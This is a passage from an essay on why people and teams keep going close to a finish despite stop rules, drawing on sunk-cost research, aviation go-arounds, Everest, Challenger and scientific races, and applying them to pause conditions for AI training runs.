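In nearly all of these experiments, participants read a page about an imaginary company and decide whether it should spend more money. A wrong decision loses the company money, whereas continuing research that should stop for safety reasons may harm other people. As in the research on motivation, nobody ordered the participants to stop, so even the best of these studies measure only reluctance to give up a poor investment.

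Using managers as participants doesn't solve this. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester ran two experiments with innovation managers and found that a manager's past mistake affects how they handle the next new product. Persisting with a failing project had a different effect from abandoning a promising one too early. This could matter to a laboratory that paused once and later decided it needn't have, but the experiments only covered decisions about products.

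*Decision-making and behavior fluidity* is an exception because it also measured attention to safety. In the laboratory study, spending on safety was lowest in the middle of projects and higher at the beginning and end. If finishing crowded out every other aim, that spending should have been lowest at the end. Road construction records showed a similar pattern, with worker accidents peaking near the midpoint.

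This is the most direct evidence here against assuming that what holds for profit also holds for safety. It also resembles the drop in effort that Bonezzi and colleagues found halfway through a task, and people may cut corners on safety when they are paying the least attention to everything. But the accident records are hard to interpret, because the middle of a road project may be when the most people are doing the most dangerous work. A team can also spend a little more on safety and still finish, so this is much easier to ask of it than stopping. For example, a team could tighten its security in the last two days of a run and still refuse to halt the run.

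Moral concerns, apart from profit, may also discourage people from continuing. *Honesty and fairness reduce the sunk-cost effect* (2025) reports that past spending had less influence on decisions when continuing would be dishonest and unfair. When sunk costs were also high in these scenarios, participants were more likely to cite moral reasons for their decisions than the money. The study tested spending rather than nearness, but if the same holds for nearness, a team that has publicly promised to stop should find it harder to continue than a manager with a bad investment.

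That restraint depends on people seeing that they would be breaking the promise, so a team that has reinterpreted the rule can continue without feeling dishonest.

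## Why does one more run seem reasonable, and when is it?

The head of training can argue for her two days with arithmetic, without reinterpreting the rule, and sometimes the arithmetic will be right.

### The arithmetic of finishing

Suppose a project costs $100 million and has an even chance of producing a result worth $300 million. Completing it also carries a 1% chance of an accident that does $10,000 million of damage. On average, then, the project gains 150 (in millions) and does 100 of harm. Before anyone has spent anything, the sum is

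150 − 100 − 100 = −50

and a sensible judge would turn the project down. Now suppose it went ahead anyway and only 10 remains to spend. The other 90 is gone whatever happens next, so the sum is

150 − 10 − 100 = +40

and the same judge, with no bias and no new information, would finish it. The cost of going on has shrunk, while the possible accident still lies entirely ahead. The judge's answer changes at the halfway point, when 50 is left to spend.

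Some of the completion effect may therefore be good sense. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, an essay that casts doubt on how often the fallacy occurs, collects research suggesting that animals make this calculation quite well. Savannah sparrows defend their nests more fiercely as the eggs get closer to hatching, when each chick needs less further care. In an experiment with mice, some mothers had nursed eight pups and lost four a few hours before an intruder arrived. They fought no harder than mothers that had only ever nursed four, so the extra care they had already given made no difference.

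A research team seldom bears all the harm it might cause. If a tenth of the damage would fall on the team, it counts an average harm of 10 where the judge counts 100:

| | All the harm counted | A tenth of the harm counted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing spent yet | −50 | +40 |
| 10 left to spend | +40 | +130 |

The team would have started a project that the judge refused. Near the end, both agree that it should be finished, but the team has much more to lose by stopping.

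A small increase in the estimated risk would also end their agreement. With 10 left to spend, the judge would stop if the chance of an accident were above 1.4%, and nobody can measure the chance of a rare disaster that precisely. A pause condition usually takes effect because someone has learned something worrying, so the 1% estimated at the planning stage may be out of date. If the true figure is 2%, the judge would stop, because 150 − 10 − 200 = −60, but the team, which counts only a tenth of the harm, would carry on until the chance reached 14%.

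The sums so far also cover only stopping for good, but a pause may just postpone the finish. Suppose a pause gives staff time to halve the original 1% risk. To the judge, finishing afterwards is worth 150 − 10 − 50 = 90, minus any loss from the delay. Finishing at once is worth only 40, so the judge would accept any delay with a loss below 50. For the team, the pause raises the value of finishing from 130 to 135, so it would resist any delay with a loss above 5. Both calculations are correct, but the judge and the team would disagree about any delay with a loss between 5 and 50.

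### How much work is left

The case for finishing depends on the estimate that only 10 is left to spend. People tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, a bias psychologists call the planning fallacy, and the chip project that Ford and Sterman described shows how large the error can be. At its deadline, the team seemed to need about nine more weeks but took 47, roughly five times as long. If the imaginary project's estimate of 10 is too low by the same factor, 50 is left to spend and the judge's +40 falls to zero.

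A team can also make this mistake one extension at a time. It spends the last 10, finds that it needs another 10, and repeats the calculation. The answer is +40 every time, so each extension looks justified, even if the team would have refused the total had it known it at the start. Before accepting "two more days", it would help to know how often the same people have said it before.

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that it is often rational to consider past spending when deciding whether to continue, partly because it is evidence of how close the project is to success. A project that has failed to finish on a given budget may need a lot more money, but they think heavy past investment usually means that success is closer. In their model, past spending is irrelevant only if the chance of success at the next step never changes.

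Whether failure so far is encouraging depends on what the team knew at the start. A person looking for a key in a desk with ten drawers is in a similar position. If she knows the key is in the desk, she can be certain after nine empty drawers that it is in the tenth. If she thought there was only a 50% chance that it was in the desk, the chance that it is in the last drawer is now one in eleven. That is better than the one in twenty chance she had with the first drawer, but she should now be fairly sure that the key is somewhere else.

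The judge's +40 depends on the chance of success still being one half near the end. This makes sense if nobody can see the result until the work is finished. If the project was more like the uncertain search, and the result could have turned up at any stage but didn't, the chance has fallen to one in eleven. The average gain is then about 27, and 27 − 10 − 100 = −83. AI developers usually have some idea of which case they are in, because they test their models during training. There is more reason to continue a run that has improved steadily than one that has shown nothing but is close to finishing.

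### Defences of carrying on

McAfee and colleagues give two other reasons for honouring sunk costs: reputation, and limits on money and time. A team that drops its projects may struggle to find partners for the next one. A team with little time left may not be able to recover what it spends on starting something new, so continuing its current project can be sensible.

People also learn by finishing. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* imagines a decision-maker that is over-optimistic about new projects and always switches to whichever looks best. It avoids the sunk-cost fallacy but never finishes anything. *Mnemonomics* (2011) suggests that the bias may make up for imperfect memory. People forget why they began a project, and the amount they spent reminds them that they once had good reasons. The paper also reports an experiment that lends this idea some support. The explanation seems plausible for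 a project that has changed hands several times, but less so for a two-month training run whose planners are still on the team.

A newer defence starts from the fact that people often can't rank their options. *Choices without preferences* (2025) argues that the sunk-cost effect can arise in rational people with such incomplete preferences. Someone who can't say which of two research programmes is better has to pick one somewhat arbitrarily, and can then reasonably stay with it to avoid switching back and forth. IESE Business School's *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* (2025) applies this to managers and gives examples of persistence that paid off. Tu Youyou, a Chinese chemist looking for a malaria treatment, went through some 2,000 traditional recipes before she identified an effective compound in wormwood. Apple's Lisa computer was an expensive failure in 1983, but its windows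 and menus went into the Macintosh a year later.

These cases are weak evidence about how often persistence succeeds, because the school chose them knowing how they had ended. They do show how much can be lost by stopping too early. A manager who had halted Tu's search halfway through the recipes would have had sensible reasons, and nobody would have learned what had been lost. Continuing too long leaves a failed product or an accident that people can examine. Organisations may therefore learn more about continuing too long than about stopping too early, and a company that reviews only its disasters will tend to become too cautious.

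Still, all these defences are about wasted money and time, and none of them counts harm to outsiders.

### Almost winning

A run that nearly works can make a team more eager to try again than one that fails completely. Researchers have studied something similar in gambling, where a near-miss is a loss that looks almost like a win. For *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry* (2009), Clark, Lawrence and colleagues built a slot machine with two reels of six pictures. The player or the computer chose a picture on the left reel, and the player won 50 pence if the right reel stopped on the same one. On a third of the spins, the right reel stopped one position away from a match.

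The 40 players found these near-misses less pleasant than other losses but reported a stronger desire to keep playing after them. The desire was stronger only when players had chosen the picture themselves, although their choice didn't affect the odds. In brain scans of another 15 people, near-misses activated some of the areas that respond to wins. Clark and colleagues suggest that players took near-misses as a sign that they were getting better at the game. If that is right, a team that designed its own run should be more tempted to try again than an outsider who sees the same disappointing result.

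The evidence that near-misses make people play longer is poor, even if they make people want to continue. Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019), in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, paid students to play a game in which each turn cost 5 cents and a win paid 40. After 300 turns, the wins stopped without warning. Some students got near-misses in their place, and others got losses that looked less like a win. Among the 178 students who got that far, the two groups didn't differ significantly in how long they kept playing. Two similar experiments with pigeons also found no clear difference.

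Pisklak and colleagues found faults in the earlier studies too. In one often-cited experiment, a near-miss came just before every win during the first phase, so a player who saw a near-miss had a 75% chance of winning on the next turn and good reason to continue.

The dispute continues. Palmer, Ferrari and Clark (2024), in *The near-miss effect in online slot machine gambling*, ran preregistered experiments with about 150 to 170 people each. After near-misses, players were more motivated to continue, started the next spin sooner and bet more. Players also found near-misses more pleasant than other losses, the reverse of the 2009 result. The experiments did not measure how long people played. King-Parker and Sharman (2026), summarizing the debate in *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette*, mention the criticism that Pisklak and colleagues left out features such as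 spinning reels, which may be needed for the effect. They also describe a study of real casino roulette in which near-misses changed where players put their next bet but didn't make them play longer.

For a research team, this suggests that a near-miss may raise enthusiasm and perhaps the size of the next bet, but nobody has shown that it makes people unable to stop. Clark and colleagues point out that someone practising at a target learns from a shot that only just misses. Similarly, a research run that almost works, unlike a near-miss on a slot machine, may be evidence that the method needs a small correction. The team should be able to say what it would change and why that should help, because otherwise it is relying on luck.

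### The twentieth run

Each extra run can also look safer than the habit of allowing extra runs. Suppose a run carries a 2% chance of a serious accident, and the chance is the same every time. The chance of at least one accident in 20 runs is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

or about one in three. The twentieth run is no more dangerous than the first, and if the benefit of each run justifies a 2% risk, twenty runs can justify the total. The mistake is to approve each one because 2% sounds small, without asking how many more there will be. To keep the total risk at 2% over 20 runs, a company could accept only about 0.1% on each.

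A record without accidents is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. If the risk of an accident is 2% per run, a team has a 68% chance of getting through 19 runs without one. If the risk is 5%, the chance is still 38%. Nineteen runs without an accident therefore do little to show which risk is the real one, though people on the team may well take them as proof that the safety staff worry too much.

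### How preferences change as the result comes near

In the arithmetic of finishing, the judge changed course because less remained to be spent. People may also change course just because a reward is close. Most people value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. Under hyperbolic discounting, its value falls steeply at first, then more gradually as the wait gets longer. In a simple version, a reward worth V that arrives in D months is worth V/(1 + D) today.

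Suppose a research result is worth 100 and will arrive in D months. Stopping would give up the result but bring a safety benefit worth 200, six months later than the result would have come. The team compares 100/(1 + D) with 200/(7 + D):

| Months until the result | Result, valued today | Safety benefit, valued today |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.7 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 1 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| 0 | 100.0 | 28.6 |

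The team prefers safety when the result is more than five months away, but prefers the result once it is closer than that. Economists call this a preference reversal. It happens even though the team has learned nothing new and neither benefit has changed in value. It wouldn't happen under exponential discounting, in which a reward loses the same percentage of its value for every month of waiting, because the six extra months of waiting would always reduce the later reward's value by the same percentage.

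The formula is deliberately steep, since it halves the value of anything a month away. A gentler version is V/(1 + kD), where a smaller k means more patience. The team then changes its mind 6 − 1/k months before the result. If k is 0.2, that is one month before, and if k is below one-sixth, the team never changes its mind.

People reverse their preferences in experiments, but not reliably. In *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, Kirby and Herrnstein report that 34 of 36 people switched from a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one as both drew nearer. A review, *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?*, describes a study in which people chose a healthy snack more often a week ahead than when the snacks were in front of them. George Ainslie, who proposed the theory, notes that people didn't show the pattern with small sums paid during a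 single session but regularly do when they wait weeks or longer for money.

A stricter test did not support the formula's prediction. For *In search of the preference reversal zone*, Glautier, Eisenbarth and Macaskill (2022) first estimated how steeply each person discounted imaginary sums of money. They then offered each of 107 people a choice between £820 and a later £1,000, at delays where the formula predicted that person would switch. Very few switched, and most took the smaller sum whether it was available now or later, so they were more impatient than predicted. Glautier and colleagues think shorter delays might have revealed the switch. The five-month figure in the example therefore illustrates a possible mechanism but is not a sound basis for predicting when a real team will change its mind.

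Newall and Peacey (2026), in *It will be worth it, in the end*, propose that people weigh the future sensibly but only as far ahead as they can picture it, so impatience may not be the cause. On this theory, a team two days from a result pictures the result vividly but hardly pictures an accident next year. The paper is theoretical, so the idea still needs testing, but it suggests that asking the team to describe next year in detail might help. This would not commit the team to a decision in advance, which Newall and Peacey warn can limit flexibility when circumstances change.

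Whatever makes one more run seem reasonable, it helps to ask what the team would have wanted a year earlier. The judge in the first example would have said in advance that a project with only 10 left to spend should be finished, while the team in the discounting example would have said that it should stop. A pause condition records that earlier answer, and a team that wants to override it should be able to name something it has learned since.

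### When someone else has ordered the stop

The team decides for itself until someone with authority orders a halt. After that, it can take a good argument for finishing to that person, but it can no longer act on the argument alone.

The time left and the progress so far are still worth reporting. An official who thinks a run has two months left may decide differently on hearing that it has two days, or that the tests have gone better than expected. But the official may also know something about the danger that the team doesn't. The team's +40 depends on a 1% risk, and someone with good reason to believe the risk is 2% would calculate −60. The team is also badly placed to settle the disagreement, because a team that counts only a tenth of the harm will accept ten times the risk that the judge would.

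Once a team has been ordered to halt, McAfee and colleagues' argument from reputation favors stopping, because being known to ignore such orders will hurt the team more than being known to finish what it starts may help it. Their argument from limited time is sound when delay would destroy the opportunity, as it might with a living sample or a rival close behind. It is weaker for a training run that can restart from a saved copy. The excitement of a near-miss and a preference that appeared only in the last few weeks are not reasons for the official to change the order.

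An operator who needs time to shut down a process plant safely is still obeying the order to stop, but should be able to say when the shutdown will be complete.

The order may be mistaken. In the example, though, stopping with 10 left to spend loses at most 140 on average, and only if there was no danger and the team can never resume. Continuing wrongly can lose far more. If the true risk is 5%, the expected result is 150 − 10 − 500 = −360. A team that can restart later has even less to lose by obeying, so the head of training should halt the run first and argue for her two days while it is stopped.

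## How often do trained people obey a stop rule close to the finish?

Airline pilots must abandon a landing that isn't going properly, and flight recorders show whether they did. This makes aviation the best-measured case of trained people facing a stop rule near the end of a task.

Most airlines require a crew to go around, which means climbing away and trying again, if the approach is not stabilised at a set height or becomes unstable below it. The usual guidance sets this height at 1,000 feet above the ground in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather. In a stabilised approach, the aircraft is lined up with the runway, on the right descent path and close to its target speed. It is sinking no faster than 1,000 feet a minute, and its wheels and flaps are set for landing.

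In *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report for the Flight Safety Foundation, Blajev and Curtis (2017) estimate that 3.5 to 4% of approaches are unstable. Crews abandon only about 3% of these. In 10,000 approaches, roughly 400 break the stability rule and about 12 of those end in a go-around. Crews land the other 388 or so, nearly always safely. Even so, they estimate that going around could prevent about half of all accidents, though they call the studies behind that figure somewhat subjective.

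### Why pilots land anyway

The project surveyed 2,340 pilots about a recent unstable approach or go-around. It randomly assigned those who had experienced both to recall one or the other, so this group's results could reflect differences between the flights but not between bold and cautious pilots.

Pilots who recalled landing had seen much less danger than those who recalled going around, rating the risk 2.4 out of 6 rather than 4.2. They attributed their decision mainly to their own experience and the crew's competence. Hardly anyone in either group blamed pressure from the company. Across the whole survey, 56% of pilots who described a go-around remembered someone prompting the crew to go around, compared with 13% of those who described landing.

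Pilots who land safely have a reason to remember the approach as less dangerous than it was. But these pilots also tended to agree that they should not have made the decision they did, which is hard to explain by flattering memories.

The published results don't isolate the effect of being close to the runway. Among the randomly assigned pilots, the trouble began after the set height in 23% of the go-arounds but only 15% of the landings. If nearness alone were enough to make pilots continue, late trouble should have led to fewer go-arounds. But late trouble is also more dangerous, so the danger may have pushed pilots to go around while nearness pushed them to land.

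### Do these errors cluster near the destination?

Accident investigators use the term "plan continuation" for keeping to the original plan after conditions have changed enough to call for another. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 accidents in which the crew's behavior was a cause, and found tactical decision errors in 25. Orasanu and Martin (1998), in *Errors in Aviation Decision Making*, found that crews in these cases often continued when another course would have been more prudent. They suggest four causes: ambiguous signs of trouble, underestimated risk, conflicting goals, and a failure to think through the consequences.

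NASA (2009) gives the example of Flight 1420, which left Dallas for Little Rock more than two hours late. The crew knew about thunderstorms near the airport but thought they had time to land. As the wind reports got worse, they discussed whether landing was still legal, but not whether to continue the approach. Checking the rule seems to have replaced considering whether to continue. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and eleven people died.

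In *Pressing the Approach*, Berman and Dismukes (2006) examined this accident and 18 others and found two prevalent themes, plan continuation and snowballing workload. They concluded that almost any experienced crew, knowing only what these crews knew at the time, would have been vulnerable to similar errors. But a collection of accidents leaves out crews who pressed on and landed safely, so it can't show how common plan continuation is or whether it increases near the destination.

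In *An Assessment of Thunderstorm Penetrations and Deviations by Commercial Aircraft*, Rhoda and Pawlak (1999) tracked arrivals at Dallas-Fort Worth on nine stormy days, regardless of how the flights turned out. Aircraft that met heavy storms flew through them 26% of the time (157 of 611) when they were more than 25 km from the airport, and 90% of the time (266 of 297) when they were within 25 km.

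Other things besides distance to the runway change in those last 25 km. Pilots have less room to turn, more to do and a less reliable radar picture. They are also more likely to be following another aircraft, and followers were more willing to enter a storm. That influence is absent for aircraft with nobody ahead of them for at least ten minutes. Of these, 22 of 51 (43%) flew through heavy storms near the airport, and the totals imply that 57 of 247 (23%) did so farther out. This difference is still large, but much smaller than the headline rise from 26% to 90%. Much of the headline rise may therefore come from seeing someone else get through.

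Aircraft running more than 15 minutes late also flew through heavy storms more often, in 51% of encounters compared with 15% for the rest.

Private pilots show a weaker version of the same pattern. Batt and O'Hare (2005), in *General Aviation Pilot Behaviours in the Face of Adverse Weather*, studied Australian reports of pilots who flew into cloud or similar conditions when they were meant to fly only where they could see. Of the 123 cases with a known position, 27.6% happened in the last fifth of the planned distance, compared with the 20% expected from an even spread. Pilots who acted to avoid the weather did so earlier, on average before halfway.

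Batt and O'Hare interpret this as a growing tendency to press on, but more practical explanations are also possible. Pilots can see the weather where they take off but have to rely on a forecast for their destination. And after halfway, the destination is closer than the departure point, so continuing may be the shortest route to a landing.

Simulator studies can hold the weather constant, but their results conflict. In *Effects of distance flown on pilot decision making in continued flight* (2024), 36 licensed pilots flew two simulated flights into worsening weather. Those who had already flown farther were more likely to continue in the coastal scenario. Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare (2002) found nearly the opposite. Pilots who met bad weather early flew farther into it before diverting than pilots who met it late, and were more optimistic about conditions. This suggests that they continued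 because they misread the weather, rather than because they were reluctant to waste the journey. The errors do seem to cluster near the destination, but it is much less certain that being near the destination causes them.

### Turnaround times on Everest

Climbers on Everest have limited oxygen and need daylight to get down, so teams set a turnaround time, after which everyone should head back however close they are to the top. On May 10, 1996, two commercial expeditions led by Rob Hall and Scott Fischer tried to reach the summit. Jon Krakauer, a journalist on Hall's team, writes in *Into Thin Air* (1997) that Hall had mentioned both one o'clock and two o'clock but never settled on either.

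Three of Hall's clients turned back before noon, when they realised they would be too late. Most of the climbers who reached the summit got there after 2 p.m. Fischer arrived at about 3:40. Hall waited for Doug Hansen, a client he had turned back just below the summit a year earlier, who arrived after 4:00. A storm caught the climbers on the way down, and five members of the two expeditions died, including both leaders.

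Michael Roberto (2002), in *Lessons from Everest*, blames a combination of causes. The climbers had put a lot of money and effort into the attempt, the leaders were overconfident, and the weather in recent seasons had been unusually calm. People also kept their doubts to themselves. Neal Beidleman, a junior guide on Fischer's team, said afterwards that he hadn't always spoken up when perhaps he should have. Small delays, such as waiting for someone to fix ropes, then made each other worse.

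D. Christopher Kayes (2004), in *The 1996 Mount Everest Climbing Disaster*, puts more weight on learning. He argues that the teams had a single narrow goal and relied heavily on their leaders, so they couldn't adapt when the problem changed from reaching the summit to getting down alive. Other writers emphasise commercial pressure. Hall had got no clients to the top the previous year, and he and Fischer were competing for customers.

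The three climbers who turned back were still about three hours from the summit, which fits the idea that stopping is easier farther away. But they were also among those least likely to make it in time, so they had less to give up. A single day on one mountain can't settle which explanation is right. Either way, the turnaround time was a poor stop rule, because the leader never fixed the hour and nobody could say exactly when they had broken it.

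### How success wears down a rule

If people break a rule and nothing happens, they can stop taking it seriously long before they are close to a result. Most airlines require a go-around when an approach fails a single test, but many program their flight-data systems to report only approaches that fail more than one. A pilot who lands after failing just one test will therefore probably hear nothing about it. Fewer than half of the pilots who recalled an unstable landing said their company reprimanded people for such landings.

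Managers often don't know how rarely the rule is obeyed. In a companion survey of 128 managers by the same project, the guesses of those willing to make one averaged 20% compliance for the industry and 34% for their own company. The sample was small, and Blajev and Curtis suspect that the managers who replied were the more concerned ones.

They call the result the normalisation of deviance, a term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle's booster rockets had rubber seals that hot gas was never supposed to damage. From the second flight onwards, engineers found damaged seals on some of the returned boosters. They studied the damage, judged the risk acceptable and cleared the next flight, and over the years they came to accept more damage. The evening before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at the boosters' manufacturer advised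 against flying in the cold. Their managers reversed the advice after NASA challenged it. A seal failed and seven astronauts died.

Vaughan argues that the people involved were mostly following their own procedures, and that each acceptance made the next one look reasonable. Pilots, by contrast, often know they are breaking company policy. The situation Vaughan describes is harder for anyone enforcing a stop, because a search for violations would have found very little.

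Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested part of this idea in experiments. A near-miss here is a success that was almost a disaster, unlike a near-miss on a slot machine. In one experiment, participants controlled an imaginary Mars rover and decided whether to drive on when a dust storm might damage it. Those who knew that the rover had already come through similar conditions were more willing to drive, although everyone had the same figures for the danger. The earlier success apparently made the drive feel less risky without changing their estimate of the odds.

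Pilots get plenty of this misleading experience. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Accidents involving Visual Flight Rules pilots in Instrument Meteorological Conditions* counts 101 reports of visual-only pilots flying into conditions that require instruments in the decade to June 2019. Nine of these were accidents, which killed 21 people. The pilots in the other 92 may have been badly frightened, but they could also have concluded that they could cope. As with repeated training runs, the risk adds up over many flights even when each one ends well.

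### Bias or a badly set rule?

Pilots have a serious argument that the rule is too strict. In the survey, they thought an aircraft should be on its proper path by about 800 feet, but that they could correct its speed and rate of descent at heights as low as 500 feet. Going around has dangers too. Crews report that one in ten go-arounds has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits, and accidents during go-arounds kill more people on average than landing accidents.

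Blajev and Curtis largely accept the argument. They propose that crews should aim to be stable by 500 feet, but should have to go around only if they are still unstable at 300. To check that this leaves enough height, they take an extreme case, an aircraft sinking at 1,500 feet a minute with its engines idling. US rules allow eight seconds for the engines to deliver the power for a climb. If the aircraft kept sinking at the same rate all that time, it would lose

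(1,500 ÷ 60) × 8 = 200 feet

which leaves 100 to spare. They recommended trying the new rule in service before adopting it.

The change would raise the compliance rate even if every pilot flew as before, because many approaches that now count as violations would be stable by 300 feet. Much of the 97% therefore probably reflects disagreement about the height at which an approach must be stable, and it would be wrong to quote the figure as a measure of bias.

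Most crews seem to continue an unstable approach even when a bad runway gives them an additional reason to stop, which suggests that they don't ignore the rule only when it is too strict. The randomly assigned pilots recalled water, snow or ice on the runway in 12% of the go-arounds they described and 6% of the landings. If those memories are representative, a bad runway roughly doubles the share of unstable approaches that crews abandon, from 3% to about 6%. This estimate is rough because it relies on self-reports, and not every bad runway makes a landing unsafe.

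Nearness also can't explain why compliance differs between airlines. A couple of airlines told the project, off the record, that their crews comply almost every time, though those crews are as close to the runway as any others. The claim may be too optimistic, since managers elsewhere greatly overestimated their own compliance figures. If it is even roughly true, the way a company runs its rule can outweigh any effect of being close to the runway.

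### From the runway to the laboratory

The 3% figure can't be applied directly to research teams. A pilot knows how far away the runway is, whereas a team can only guess how close it is to a breakthrough. Stopping may also set a team back months or let a rival get the result first, while a pilot who goes around usually loses some minutes and fuel, then lands at the same airport. If crews rarely accept so small a delay, it would be unwise to expect researchers to readily accept a much larger one. Everest is closer to research in how much stopping can set people back, since clients had paid up to $65,000 and would have had to wait a year to try again.

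Other differences favor the research team. A pilot descending at a normal 700 feet a minute has about 43 seconds before touchdown when the aircraft is at 500 feet, and has to decide while flying it. The head of training has two days to decide and can ask people who have no stake in the run. Halting the run also doesn't create a new danger, whereas a go-around can.

Pilots who ignore the rule also find out within a minute whether they landed safely, while the harm from a model may appear long after its developers have finished it, or somewhere they aren't looking. A team could repeat a mistake for a long time without any feedback.

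The rule for landings applies to about one approach in 25, so crews get many chances to learn that ignoring it is normal. Staff could also get used to ignoring OpenAI's automatic alarms if they go off often. A company may reach a capability threshold only once a year or less often, so its staff have less chance to get used to ignoring the rule. They also get less practice at stopping, and even pilots, who train for go-arounds, rarely perform one.

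## What do teams and rivals add to the pressure?

The head of training can ask her team about the two days instead of deciding alone, and colleagues might tell her she has lost sight of the risk. But most of them have worked on the run as long as she has, and they may have heard that a rival company is about to finish a similar model.

### Groups and individuals

Staw's participants decided alone, but organisations often leave such decisions to committees. In 1993 the management researcher Glen Whyte compared individuals with groups and found that groups escalated their commitment more often and more severely.

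*Investment Decisions by Individuals and Groups in 'Sunk Cost' Situations* (1998) found the sunk-cost effect in both individuals and groups. Within the groups, majorities that made the sunk-cost error had more influence than minorities that reasoned better.

If majorities usually win, a group can magnify a change in what its members think. Suppose 30% of people would continue a project early on, and 70% would continue it near the end. If groups of three voted, about 22% would continue early on and 78% near the end. For groups of nine, the figures would be about 10% and 90%. A group would therefore be more cautious than its average member until the project was close enough to success that most people wanted to continue, and less cautious afterwards. This assumes that people make up their own minds, since a group that always follows its boss is as cautious as the boss.

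Poor judgment in groups may also take time to develop. In *Comparison of allocations by individuals and interacting groups* (2001), individuals and groups of three made a series of decisions about a failing investment. The groups put in more money than the individuals, but only after several decisions. A committee that has already approved two extensions may be a worse judge of the third than one meeting for the first time.

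How a group makes decisions also seems to matter. In *Decision rules, escalation of commitment and sensitivity to framing*, Curseu, Schruijer and Fodor tested 233 professionals with experience managing projects. Some groups had to reach a decision together, while others used a consultative rule, where a leader usually hears everyone and then decides. Deciding together made groups more prone to escalation when they had spent money, but less prone when they had spent time. That is mildly encouraging for researchers, who mostly invest time.

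*The Impact of Group Dynamics on Escalating Commitment*, which reports three experiments, found that members of larger teams felt less committed to the project, so the evidence doesn't support a simple rule that groups are worse at stopping. There is even less evidence that a meeting will correct one person's bias, particularly if the people at the meeting approved the project. *Escalation Of Commitment In Groups And The Moderating Effects Of Information Framing* found that groups escalated their commitment when they were responsible for the earlier investment.

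### Why bad news doesn't reach the top

A team may seem to have a majority for continuing when it doesn't. In 1974 the management writer Jerry Harvey described a family that drove to Abilene, Texas, on a very hot day because each of them thought the others wanted to go, when none of them did. A training team could continue in the same way even if every member privately thought the last two days weren't worth the risk.

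People tend to keep bad news to themselves even when it isn't their fault. In a 1970 experiment by Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser, participants who had to give a stranger a message were less likely to pass on the news if it was bad. Of 40 employees interviewed for a 2003 study by Frances Milliken and colleagues, 85% had at some point felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. They most often feared that others would think badly of them.

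*The Abilene Paradox of Escalation* (2004), a blog essay, connects Harvey's story to Taurus, a computer project at the London Stock Exchange. The exchange's chief executive wanted to cancel it, but people kept assuring him that everything was fine. He eventually cancelled it and resigned the next day. A single case told in hindsight is weak evidence, but it shows how someone with full authority to stop a project can lack the information to do so.

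People are probably even less willing to report a fault when a project is almost finished. Early on, reporting a fault leads to some extra work, but near the end it can delay a launch that everybody is waiting for. Anyone who has known about the fault for months also has to explain why they didn't mention it sooner.

### The reward for being first

Scientists earn credit for a discovery mainly by publishing it first, so teams fear being scooped by a rival that publishes before them. This fear gives a team a reason to keep going that has nothing to do with its own progress.

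In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured the penalty for losing such a race. Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins and deposit them in a shared database, which usually keeps each entry hidden for two to six months, until about the time the paper appears. If two teams deposit the same protein before either entry becomes public, they must have been working on it independently. Hill and Stein found 1,611 of these races between 1999 and 2017.

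The losing papers were nearly 20% less likely than the winning ones to appear in a top-ten journal. They received 21% fewer citations, but that was still 44% of each pair's total. Losing did more lasting harm to newcomers, whose later work received 34% fewer citations, compared with 16% for established scientists.

Structural biologists overestimate how much they stand to lose to rivals. In a survey of 822 of them, the average guess was that a team had a 27% chance of being beaten between submitting a paper and publishing it, and would then get 59% fewer citations than the winner. The real chance was about 3%. Multiplying the chance of being beaten by the share of citations lost gives an expected loss of about 16% of a paper's citations using the scientists' guesses, and about 0.6% using the real figures. Fear of rivals could therefore make people resist a pause that would do them little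 harm.

These figures come from teams that had already finished, unlike a team that pauses. Hill and Stein also looked at teams that lost after collecting their data but before depositing a result. These teams took 1.4 years longer to deposit than teams that lost later, and used the time to add proteins and analysis, which made up for some of the growing penalty. Coming second with unfinished work is a bigger setback, but the work still has some value.

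Competition also affects how carefully people work. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) predicted how many citations each protein would attract, based on facts that researchers could see before they began. They compared projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with projects at the 10th. The more promising projects were about 60% more likely to end up in a race. Teams finished them about two and a half months sooner, and the results scored 0.7 standard deviations lower on technical quality.

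Because promising proteins might be harder to study, Hill and Stein took the size of the proteins into account, but the quality gap shrank by only about a tenth. A protein's promise also had less effect on quality in publicly funded groups that cared less about publishing first. The difference in speed is less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant when Hill and Stein compared projects by the same lead scientist.

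In a survey experiment, 309 structural biologists imagined a project with promising early results. Those told that a rival was likely said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told that a rival was unlikely. They planned only slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4% lower on a list that included repeating key experiments. People may overstate how careful they would be, but a team that would cut six months from a project to beat a rival is unlikely to accept a long pause willingly.

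Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality by studying the same proteins again, but the first improvement took 3.1 years on average. That delay is tolerable for a poor protein model, but if a company rushes the security around an AI model, someone may steal or misuse the model before anyone can fix the security.

### Rivalry without nearness, and nearness without rivalry

AI companies compete for customers, investors and staff as well as credit, so the citation figures don't show how much a company would lose by coming second. But *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026, states that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research.

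The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, who have more power than almost anyone to slow their own companies. They have an obvious reason to blame competition for not using that power, but they also asked for tools that could constrain them, which would be odd if competition were only an excuse. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI developer Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved.

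OpenAI paused training on its own in 2026, so companies can still stop despite the pressure, at least for a short time.

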